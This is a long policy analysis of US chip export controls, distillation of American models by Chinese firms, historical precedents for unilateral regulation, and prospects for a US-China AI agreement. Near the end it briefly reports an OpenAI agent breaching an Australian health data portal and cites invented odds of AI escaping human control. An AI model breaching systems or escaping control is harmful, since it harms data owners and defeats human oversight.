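These are the companies' own figures, and a large percentage cut may still leave plenty to copy. Chinese companies took 180 million messages from Anthropic's models. A 90% cut would leave 18 million, and a 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to improve its small model. The comparison is rough, since a message without its reasoning is less useful for training than a complete example. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk also thinks hiding the reasoning protects coding skills less well, because customers can still see much of what the model does while coding.

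### How much computing power China has

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve analysis | High-end AI capacity in each country | about 5 to 1 |
| Parrack | All AI computing power in each country | 9 to 1 |
| Parrack | One leading developer in each country | 3.5 to 1 |
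| Study cited by Anthropic | Each country's AI sector, if Washington tightens its controls | 11 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Leading developers, including chips the Chinese rent abroad | 16 to 1 |
| Analysis cited by Anthropic | Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 |
| Analysis cited by Anthropic | Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2027 | 50 to 1 |

The last two rows compare what two companies make in a year, while the others compare what developers have or could use. Those two rows omit the chips that Google and Amazon design and those of Huawei's Chinese competitors. Still, the difference between 25 to 1 in production and 9 to 1 in use suggests that Chinese developers rely heavily on foreign chips. They bought some legally and rent some in Southeast Asia, and others reach China illegally. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others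 with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

The Institute for Progress's reasoning implies that each doubling of an advantage in computing power adds a little over three months to a developer's lead. At that rate, the 12 to 24 month lead Anthropic forecasts would take about 13 times as much computing power as rivals have for 12 months, 46 times for 18 months, and 170 times for 24 months. The bottom of Anthropic's range therefore looks achievable if distillation stops completely. An 18-month lead would require limiting Chinese developers to roughly what Huawei is expected to make in 2027, and none of the estimates comes close to the advantage needed for 24 months. Anthropic could reply that computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research, which is possible but untested.

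The forecast looks worse if Parrack's 3.5 to 1 is the right figure for individual companies. By the same method, chips alone would then give the United States a lead of about six months, roughly its current lead, and stopping distillation would add almost nothing.

### Have the controls worked so far?

Graylin and Rosenwasser say that three years of tightening chip restrictions failed to open a lasting gap, and that the gap instead narrowed. They think the restrictions may have sped this up by forcing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient alternative. As further evidence, they cite Chinese models' large share of OpenRouter traffic, up from under 2% in late 2024. But that share mostly reflects price, and chip controls can't stop Americans from choosing a cheap model that already exists.

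Anthropic attributes the same narrow gap to holes in the controls, and points out that executives at Chinese AI companies complain of a chip shortage. One called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The controls therefore probably have some effect, but nobody knows how many months they add to the gap, because nobody has observed how China would do with unrestricted access.

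GLM-5.2 is the most awkward case for Anthropic. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, and Britain's AI Security Institute found the model only four to seven months behind American models on cyber tasks. If Z.ai's claim is true, a Chinese developer can stay fairly close without Nvidia chips, although distillation may have helped. But Z.ai is on the American trade blacklist, so it would have good reason not to mention any restricted chips it had used.

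The new defences against distillation and the November limits on rented computing power are a better test of controls than the previous three years were. If China stayed close by copying models and renting chips, its models should fall further behind in 2027. Z.ai's next flagship has been delayed, partly because of the new defences, which is some evidence for this, but it is only one product from one company.

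### Costs of the controls

People who worry about Chinese self-sufficiency think that chip controls give Huawei a protected market and a better chance of replacing Nvidia. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls existed. Beijing also pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips even when Washington was willing to sell them Nvidia's H200, which supports Anthropic's argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most powerful AI it can, but China could equally be accepting slower progress now in exchange for independence later.

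Chip controls also cost American companies sales. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* explains that American technology companies need revenue from China to develop their next products, even though those sales help a rival. Nvidia bears most of this loss, while most of the benefit goes to AI developers such as Anthropic.

China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes how Xi has used China's hold over rare earths to make Trump back down from very high tariffs and to block a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings notes that American data centres depend on Chinese components. He also expects limits on remote access to be only partly effective, since they require some monitoring of data centres in several countries.

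Chinese scholars say the controls make cooperation harder. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that dialogue on sensitive technology requires political trust first, and that China would like Washington to remove its export controls. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, thinks Amodei is trying to slow China down while accepting that he will eventually need its cooperation (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Anthropic thinks a large lead makes China more willing to talk. Neither side has much evidence, though in September, with the controls in force, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

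Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States should keep its models open to the world and regulate at home anyway. Their main evidence is that China already reviews public AI services before launch and its industry still moves fast. This shows that a review need not stop progress. But China's review mostly concerns content, so it is weak evidence of how much a developer would lose by waiting 90 days to use its own model.

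### The suspicion of a commercial motive

In September China's commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay proof that America seeks "technological hegemony" in AI. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times (*GT Economic Investigates*, 2026) that the leading companies were turning a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The newspaper pointed out that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic, Amodei's company, planned a huge stock-market listing, and that Anthropic had signed contracts for computing power worth tens of billions of dollars. Karpf, an American critic, also wrote that the company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

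Amodei has denied a similar charge about Chinese open-weight models. He admitted in July that banning them would protect American companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic has also turned away some business. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that it was the only frontier developer to refuse customers anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by companies based in China or other restricted regions.

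This doesn't settle the question of motive, because refusing Chinese-owned customers also makes distillation harder. The suspicion of self-interest is strongest for the chip controls alone, since they weaken Anthropic's rivals at Nvidia's expense. It is weaker for the whole package, because compulsory tests and waiting periods would slow Anthropic down and cost it money whatever happened in China. Anthropic could still be right about chips, but because it has a stake in the policy, its forecast of a 24-month lead deserves less trust than an independent one.

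### Whose pressure the controls relieve

Controls on China do not reduce competition among American companies. Even if Chinese models were two years behind, Anthropic would still be within a few months of OpenAI and Google, and only a mandate or an agreement could relieve that pressure.

Chip controls only indirectly affect how much business American companies lose to China. They slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they don't remove Kimi K3 from the machines that already run it. They also don't limit how many customers a Chinese open-weight model can serve, because hosts outside China run it on their own chips. That could change if Chinese developers keep their best models closed, which Anthropic says they are starting to do. A company that serves every customer itself will lose sales if it lacks chips.

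In July Amodei said that China can't build more powerful models than America without American chips, and that distillation can't put China ahead but can bring it within a few months of the frontier. Customers switch to a cheap rival that is close enough, even if it never takes the lead. Defences against distillation should therefore do more to protect American companies' sales, while chip controls should do more for a government that fears being overtaken. Both take many months to work, but a company starts losing sales as soon as a release is delayed.

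Even the government's worry may not shrink as the lead grows. The United States has been ahead since 2023 and has not used its lead to justify slower development. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump says that America is ahead but still opposes a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself has urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and anyone who takes that literally will count every month spent on caution as a loss. Mowshowitz is less worried because he doubts that China, if it caught up, would push the frontier much further.

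The strategy can work only if a law requires companies to use some of the lead for caution. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, lawmakers are negotiating to put the three export-control bills that Amodei supports into a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. His safety legislation is still an outline, so Congress could easily extend the lead without adding that requirement.

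## What happened when other industries were bound at home but not abroad?

No country has yet imposed a heavy AI mandate while foreign developers stayed free of it, so estimates of the damage rest on assumptions. Other industries provide evidence. For two decades, American exporters faced a ban on foreign bribery that their rivals did not. American banks had to hold more capital than Japanese ones, and European factories have paid for carbon emissions since 2005 while most foreign factories have not. All three groups complained, and economists later studied how much business they had lost.

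### Bribery

In December 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made the United States the first country to ban payments to foreign officials for a business advantage, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*. The law was a reaction to the Watergate scandal. Gutterman writes in *Easier Done Than Said* that Congress wanted American companies to behave honestly abroad regardless of what they would lose by acting alone. European and Japanese companies could go on paying bribes, and several European governments let them deduct the bribes from their taxes.

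American companies said the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made them lose contracts to rivals who could pay bribes, and the complaint has lasted. In 2012 Donald Trump called the act "a horrible law" that put Americans at a huge disadvantage. Perlman and Sykes point out in *The political economy of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* that if the critics are right, the law mainly benefits foreign competitors and foreign economies, which makes it odd that American enforcement grew so much.

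The best-known study of the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act supports the complaint that it hurt American companies. In *Forbidden Payment*, Hines (1995) examined four indicators of American business in bribe-prone countries, including direct investment and aircraft exports, and found that all four fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies without making bribery much less important.

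Suppose officials in one country award ten contracts a year and demand a bribe for each. American companies used to win four of them but now refuse to pay bribes. If European companies win those four instead, the officials still collect ten bribes. Leakage, the share of a rule's intended effect that is lost abroad, is then 100%, and the American companies have lost four contracts.

Other evidence is less clear. Enforcement was rare for most of the law's history, so a sharp early fall is a little surprising. A later econometric study found that American investors pulled back from corrupt countries only after other governments had adopted similar laws. Trzcinski (2014) found that individual companies punished by the American authorities did not, on balance, leave the countries concerned. A company with a mine or an oilfield can't easily leave, and may stop paying bribes instead.

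The United States responded by trying to get other countries to ban foreign bribery too. In 1988 Congress asked the president to negotiate an agreement with the other rich countries of the OECD, and they signed one in December 1997. The agreement's members accounted for over 75% of world exports, according to *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* (2024). American prosecutors also used the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act against foreign companies, because it covers any company with shares listed in the United States. The German company Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in 2008. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) found that after this enforcement increased in the mid-2000s, foreign companies cut their investment in high-risk countries at least as much as American companies did.

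The convention seems to have had a similar effect. An OECD working paper, *Foreign direct investment, corruption and the OECD Anti‑Bribery Convention*, found that countries that joined reduced their investment in corrupt destinations. This made competition among members fairer but left more room for companies from countries that have not joined, including China. Ackerman and Hunt think the debate focuses too much on contracts lost to Chinese, Russian or Indian rivals, though they admit that nobody has hard statistics.

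Members also differ in how seriously they enforce the rules. Basarik Kasap (2024) cites the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo's argument that the convention's design lets countries free-ride by not prosecuting their own companies while others prosecute theirs. It is also doubtful that bribery has fallen. *Have multilateral conventions lowered bribery around the world?*, a Cato Institute article, cites research that found no significant reduction in perceived corruption after the first agreements.

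In February 2025 President Trump paused new enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, saying it harmed American competitiveness. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines, under which prosecutors are to consider whether the bribery deprived American companies of a fair chance to compete.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but its loans more expensive. Suppose shareholders expect 12% a year and depositors accept 6%. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits pays $6.48 a year for the money. A bank that uses $3 of capital and $97 of deposits pays $6.18, so it can undercut the first by 0.3 percentage points. That difference may decide which bank a large company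 borrows from.

After Latin American governments stopped repaying American banks in 1982, Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 (U.S. Code, *Banks and Banking*). Congress told regulators to set minimum levels of capital and told American officials to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks, so it had foreign competitors in mind from the start.

The banks complained about competition from Japan. In January 1987, The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking* quoted a warning that American banks would "lose out" to Japanese ones, which made riskier loans without setting aside matching reserves. The same source pointed out that American savings banks and finance companies didn't have to meet the standards either.

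It is hard to measure how much lending American banks lost to Japanese banks because of American rules. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, writes that cheaper funding had let Japanese banks capture more than a third of international lending. But Japan also had low interest rates and a government that investors expected to rescue its banks. Some of that lending would have gone to Japanese banks whatever Congress did, and nobody has separated out the part that the American rules caused.

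On 8 January 1987 the American bank regulators and the Bank of England proposed a common standard that tied a bank's required capital to the riskiness of its business. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) said that international banks themselves had been asking for a common standard. American and British officials also signalled that foreign banks wanting to expand in New York or London might have to meet the same standard. Japanese banks did a great deal of business in both cities.

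Asked that month whether other countries would follow, a British minister would only call the pact an important advance, according to Hansard's *International banking supervision*. Other countries soon did. In July 1988 supervisors from twelve countries, including Japan, agreed to the Basel accord, which required international banks to hold capital worth 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 of capital for an ordinary $100 company loan, $4 for a $100 mortgage, and none for a $100 bond from a rich country's government.

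Japan had won a concession that let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as capital, and Japanese banks owned a lot of shares. Wagster studied how bank share prices moved as news of the accord came out. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the effect on other banks' shareholders was not significant. He concluded that the accord had not removed Japan's advantage. These gains measure what investors expected, though, and the advantage they expected did not last. Japanese share prices more than halved between the end of 1989 and 1992, and much of the capital that the concession had allowed disappeared.

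The Basel Accord constrained Japanese banks. According to *The Effect of the Basel Accord on Bank Lending in Japan*, which used balance sheets from 1982 to 1999, the accord's 8% capital rule tied the growth of international banks' lending more closely to how much capital they had. The effect was smaller for banks that switched to a lower domestic standard, which they could do by giving up their foreign business.

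Japan loosened its bank capital rule when its banks were in trouble. A 1998 law let them revalue their land and count part of the gain as capital. In *Revisiting the Level Playing Field*, Allen and Chakraborty (2007) treat this as a departure from the Basel Accord. Bankers had worried from the beginning that each country's freedom to interpret the rules could undo the equal competition the accord promised, according to surveys described in *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord*.

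### Carbon: the forecast and the measurement

The European Union's emissions trading system makes about 10,000 power plants, factories and other installations hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Steel, cement and fertiliser makers have warned since it began in 2005 that production would move to countries without a carbon price.

Economists have tested this warning more thoroughly than any other claim about leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research from around the world. In 25 modelling studies, predicted leakage rates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%.

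Studies of what happened afterwards found much less, except in one respect. The table gives the reviewers' averages, which exclude studies with a serious risk of bias. The rows measure different things, so they can't be compared with one another or with the 27%. If a range includes zero, chance could explain the result.

| What might have moved | Studies pooled | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
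| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Emissions, to a company's own unregulated plants | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity generation, between American states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, looked at trade flows and found no evidence of leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, tracked where multinationals emitted carbon between 2007 and 2014. Chen and colleagues report that they found no significant shift out of Europe either.

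French and German companies responded to the EU's carbon market by setting up more subsidiaries outside it, especially in industries that trade a lot and don't need much heavy equipment. China's trial carbon markets also shifted investment elsewhere, even though the price was only about $5 a tonne. But in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies cut emissions at their unregulated sites too, so leakage there was negative.

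The reassuring findings on trade come mostly from years when European industry paid little for its emissions permits. They were cheap for much of that time, and the industries most exposed to foreign competition got theirs free.

### Carbon: free permits and the border charge

Free permits protect a factory without removing its reason to emit less. Suppose a steel mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, a permit to emit one tonne costs €80, and the EU gives the mill 1.6 free permits per tonne of steel, based on what the cleanest mills achieve. The mill buys permits for only 0.4 tonnes, so it pays €32 per tonne of steel instead of €160. Cutting emissions by 0.1 tonnes saves it €8, the same as it would save without free permits. If it moves production abroad, it loses the free permits.

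*Carbon leakage myth buster* (2015), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, called the free carbon permits planned for the years after 2020 a €160 billion subsidy, given without evidence that companies were leaving. Industry could answer that companies stayed because of the free permits. The European evidence can't settle the argument, because companies were receiving free permits during the same period in which they stayed.

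The EU's long-term answer is to charge imports instead. Since 1 January 2026 its border charge has covered iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Singh and Agarwal (2026) explain the calculation in *How the European Union's carbon tax works*. Making a tonne of steel in India releases 2.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide on average. A certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide cost a little over €75 in early 2026, so the full charge would be about €190 per tonne of steel. Importers pay less than that while European mills still get free permits. With 1.6 free permits per tonne of steel, as in the example, the buyer of Indian steel would pay for 0.94 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about €70. Importers start buying the certificates in February 2027, for goods shipped in 2026.

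An importer can deduct any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home. If India charged its mills €20 per tonne of CO2, about €51 per tonne of steel would go to the Indian government instead of Europe. That gives India a reason to price carbon even without a treaty.

India has both resisted the charge and adapted to it. Singh and Agarwal cite an estimate that it could cut India's steel exports to the EU by 24%. Shipments of iron and steel fell 13% in the first four months, although no importer had yet paid anything and other causes may have contributed. In September the BRICS countries, which include India and China, condemned such border charges as protectionist. IANS's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026) reports that an Indian business group called for stronger carbon markets at home. Officials are also negotiating over how Europe will credit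 India's own carbon price. NDTV Profit's *Carbon Is The New Cost* (2026) reports that the EU gave India no exemption in their trade deal but promised that any concession to another country would apply to India too.

The dispute reached the UN climate summit in Antalya in November. The talks collapsed mainly over fossil fuels, but the failed draft included a warning that climate measures could become disguised trade barriers, according to Hindustan Times' *The price of no climate deal* (2026).

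Small exporters have also found the paperwork a burden. Das (2026), in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, reports that some have lost European buyers and have to pay to collect emissions data.

Europe is weakening its own carbon market. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) describes the Commission's July proposal to lower the emissions cap more slowly and to keep free permits until 2038 instead of 2034, which would also delay the full border charge by four years. Companies that moved production out of the EU would lose their free permits, according to Infobae's *Bruselas da más margen a la industria para reducir emisiones* (2026). Twenty years of research found little leakage through trade, but fear of leakage is still reducing the policy's effect.

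### How AI compares

| | Bribery | Bank capital | Carbon | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly business moves | One contract at a time | Within months, as borrowers seek new loans | Slowly for steel, quickly for electricity | Quickly for customers, slowly for laboratories |
| Where the harm falls | Mostly where the official works | Spreads from bank to bank | Everywhere, wherever the factory is | The worst risks cross borders |
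| What officials can inspect in their own country | Almost nothing | The accounts of local branches | The goods, but not the emissions | The finished model, but not how the developer built it |
| Whether foreign rivals depend on the leader | Hardly | For access to New York and London | A little, for clean technology | Heavily, for chips and for models to copy |
| How many countries matter most | Dozens | About twelve | All the large emitters | Two, for frontier models |

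Leakage is at its worst in the bribery case because a government awards a fixed number of contracts, so each one an American company refuses goes to another company, probably with a bribe. The number of dangerous AI models isn't fixed, so if Anthropic spends three months testing a model, Moonshot doesn't automatically build an extra untested one.

AI services are closer to electricity than to steel in how quickly customers can switch suppliers. A company can send its requests to a different model as easily as a utility can buy power from the next state, and the American studies found signs of leakage in electricity. But AI models are not interchangeable the way electricity is. In the carbon evidence, the clearest leakage was in investment, which takes years to show up, so a legislature that checked only market share in the first few months of an AI mandate might miss new data centres and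 training runs going abroad.

Forecasts of how much carbon rules would shift trade abroad were mostly too high. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions that an AI mandate will give China the market, but only a moderate one, because the carbon rule economists tested was mild and came with heavy compensation.

Governments could compensate AI developers as Europe compensated its factories, for example by running the required tests in a government laboratory at public expense. A developer would avoid most of the cost but would still have to make its model pass. Public testing would not help with a waiting period, and Europe's experience suggests that compensation is hard to withdraw once companies depend on it.

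Bank regulators got results fastest because foreign banks, such as Japan's, couldn't be major international lenders without access to New York and London. Chinese AI developers depend much less on selling to Americans, particularly when they give their models away. Their need for American chips is a closer parallel, but Washington has so far restricted chips to hold these developers back and has not offered chips in exchange for accepting safety rules.

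How well a country can hold imports to its own rules also depends on what officials can check. Steel made with high emissions looks the same as steel made with low emissions, so Europe relies on verified data from the foreign mill, which supplies it to make the sale. A finished AI model is easier to check than steel, but duties inside the developer, such as a waiting period, are closer to the ban on bribery, because inspecting an aircraft doesn't show whether its maker bribed a minister to buy it.

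Which countries join a climate policy can matter more than how many join. Chen and colleagues estimate that covering another 10% of world emissions lowers predicted carbon leakage by 4.7 percentage points. In one model they reviewed, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort. Frontier AI development is far more concentrated than heavy industry, so a rule binding both American and Chinese developers would leave hardly any rivals outside it.

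The Basel accord and the bribery convention suggest that countries can adopt the same rules and still apply them differently. Japan relaxed its definition of capital when its banks were weak, and some members of the bribery convention rarely prosecute. Some Japanese banks escaped the 8% standard by staying in a category with lighter duties, and an AI developer could escape a common rule the same way by keeping its training compute just below the legal threshold.

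Chinese AI developers depend on the leader more than followers did in any of the earlier industries. When an American bank lent less, for example, a Japanese bank didn't become worse at lending. In this respect, the older cases probably make leakage look worse than it would be for AI.

These precedents are less encouraging about how long international agreement takes. American exporters waited twenty years for the bribery convention. Bank regulators were unusually quick, but they still took eighteen months to get from the Anglo-American proposal to the Basel accord, which is more than twice the American lead in AI.

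## Does the argument end in an international agreement?

The United States banned foreign bribery and raised its banks' capital first, and then sought agreements that would bind other countries' companies as well. People who expect AI to go the same way can make a neat argument for it:

1. A company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, so competition defeats voluntary restraint.
2. A national law solves this problem by binding all the rivals at home.
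3. A country that holds back alone loses ground to other countries, so competition defeats national restraint too.
4. Only an agreement between countries solves that problem.

The argument for compulsory rules is weaker for countries than for companies, because governments differ from companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants such rules because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. One could say the same of a single country, and that similarity gives the argument for an international agreement much of its appeal.

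### Do governments compete as companies do?

Caution should look better to a government than to a company with the same information. A company that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, while a government worries more about a rival country's army, hackers and factories, which usually change more slowly. A government also has more to fear from an accident. If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, its developer would pay for a small part of the damage, while the government would have to deal with all of it.

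Governments may also think the prize is bigger. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. The column also describes a theoretical model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and doubt about whether the prize exists. The players may both pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other won't. The leader may also pause while the laggard speeds up to overtake it. A bigger winner's advantage leaves fewer cases in which any agreement is rational, so politicians who think the winner takes everything will find it harder to reach one.

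The columnist thinks Amodei's first essay assumes a laggard that will sprint whatever the leader does. In the model, such a laggard gives up sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. Nobody has tested this against a real race. Still, it suggests that showing Beijing evidence of accidents could achieve something that chip controls can't. The columnist counts only one sentence in the essay about showing such evidence, against three paragraphs on chips.

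China may not have been racing. In 2025, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thought the Chinese did not really believe in superintelligence, since they seemed content to stay a year or two behind on models while they put AI into factories and robots. If he was right, Americans feared losing a race that China had not entered. Chinese officials have since begun to warn about AI that improves itself. A government that believes those warnings has more reason both to race and to want limits.

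The largest difference is in enforcement. A national law works because a court can make a company pay, but no court can do that to the United States or China, so an agreement between them is more like the voluntary pledges that the law was supposed to replace. It helps that only two governments have to agree to cover most frontier models, and that a government that breaks the agreement will have to negotiate trade with the other a few months later.

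### What a national law can do alone

National rules could also remove part of the risk without an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of permanently escaping human control, and the strictest American rules that would still keep the country ahead of China cut this to about 40%. Those rules would remove nearly half the risk, but the remaining risk would be far higher than people accept in other fields. The post compares it with the American limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

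How far a country can get alone depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that if Amodei's legal wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement in a model from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

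An American lead of about seven months can cover a delay of a few months. It might cover a year if Chinese developers slowed down as well, but it can't cover many years. People who think a few months would help a lot can therefore rely on a national law alone, while those who share Lifland's view need an international agreement.

Some people would reject a pause even if every country joined it. Amodei gives three reasons against one: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose AI's benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. An international agreement would address only the first. Mowshowitz, who credits the question to Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes he would not. The same question is useful for anyone who cites China in opposing American rules, because if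 they would still object after China joined, China was not their main reason.

### Who wants an agreement

In July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option of slowing down is a good way to handle the danger. They favour preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. The Institute for Progress wants the government to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare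 verification methods.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces those talks to a 2023 summit in California. When delegates met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

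In September Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. By 17 November officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

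Specialists disagree about what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo expects warnings when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. An OpenAI agent recently breached a health data portal in Australia. If the portal had been Chinese, the breach would have required a warning by Triolo's standard but perhaps not by Chan's. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had not expected a treaty either, but urged both governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

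Britain has the most ambitious official plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency next year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: humans can step in when AI goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and bad actors can't get hold of the technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call the same day, as VandeHei and Allen reported. The guardrails are broad enough for most governments to sign up to, and none of them obviously limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

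President Trump has dismissed international guardrails. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* quotes his September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But he has agreed to the warning channel, so he objects to limits rather than to all dealings with Beijing.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper citing Reuters. Johnson accepts that competition between countries defeats restraint, and concludes that America should not restrain itself. He could just as logically conclude that America should seek an agreement, unless he thinks China would refuse one or break it. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have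 a bill for an outright ban. A ban that covered only Americans would eventually use up any American lead, so a ban needs foreign partners more than a waiting period does.

Chinese officials say they favour coordination and distrust the American version. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University says governance should not become a tool to lock in one country's advantage. Industry analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". State media choose whom they quote, so these remarks are best read as views Beijing is content to publish. None includes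 a limit that Chinese developers would accept in return.

### What an agreement could check

Amodei's September essay sets out four possible agreements with China. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes them from most to least feasible. The right-hand column is an inference about what each agreement would need.

| Agreement | What each side would have to see |
|---|---|
| A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Secret programmes, which are hard to find |
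| Tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | The test results, or the model itself |
| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | What a developer's models are doing inside the company |
| A general slowdown or pause | How much computing power goes into training |

Amodei thinks a speed limit would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares it with the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express column points out that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. Amodei ranks a general slowdown as harder to negotiate than the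 speed limit, but if countries can ban only what they can detect, it may be easier to police, because chips and power lines are easier to count than the uses of a model.

Several proposals start from chips for this reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would cap the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips to verify compliance, and let people keep using today's AI applications. On his blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes a coarser deal in which the two countries would limit new data-centre capacity. He answers the objection that they don't trust each other by citing the example of the United States and the Soviet Union.

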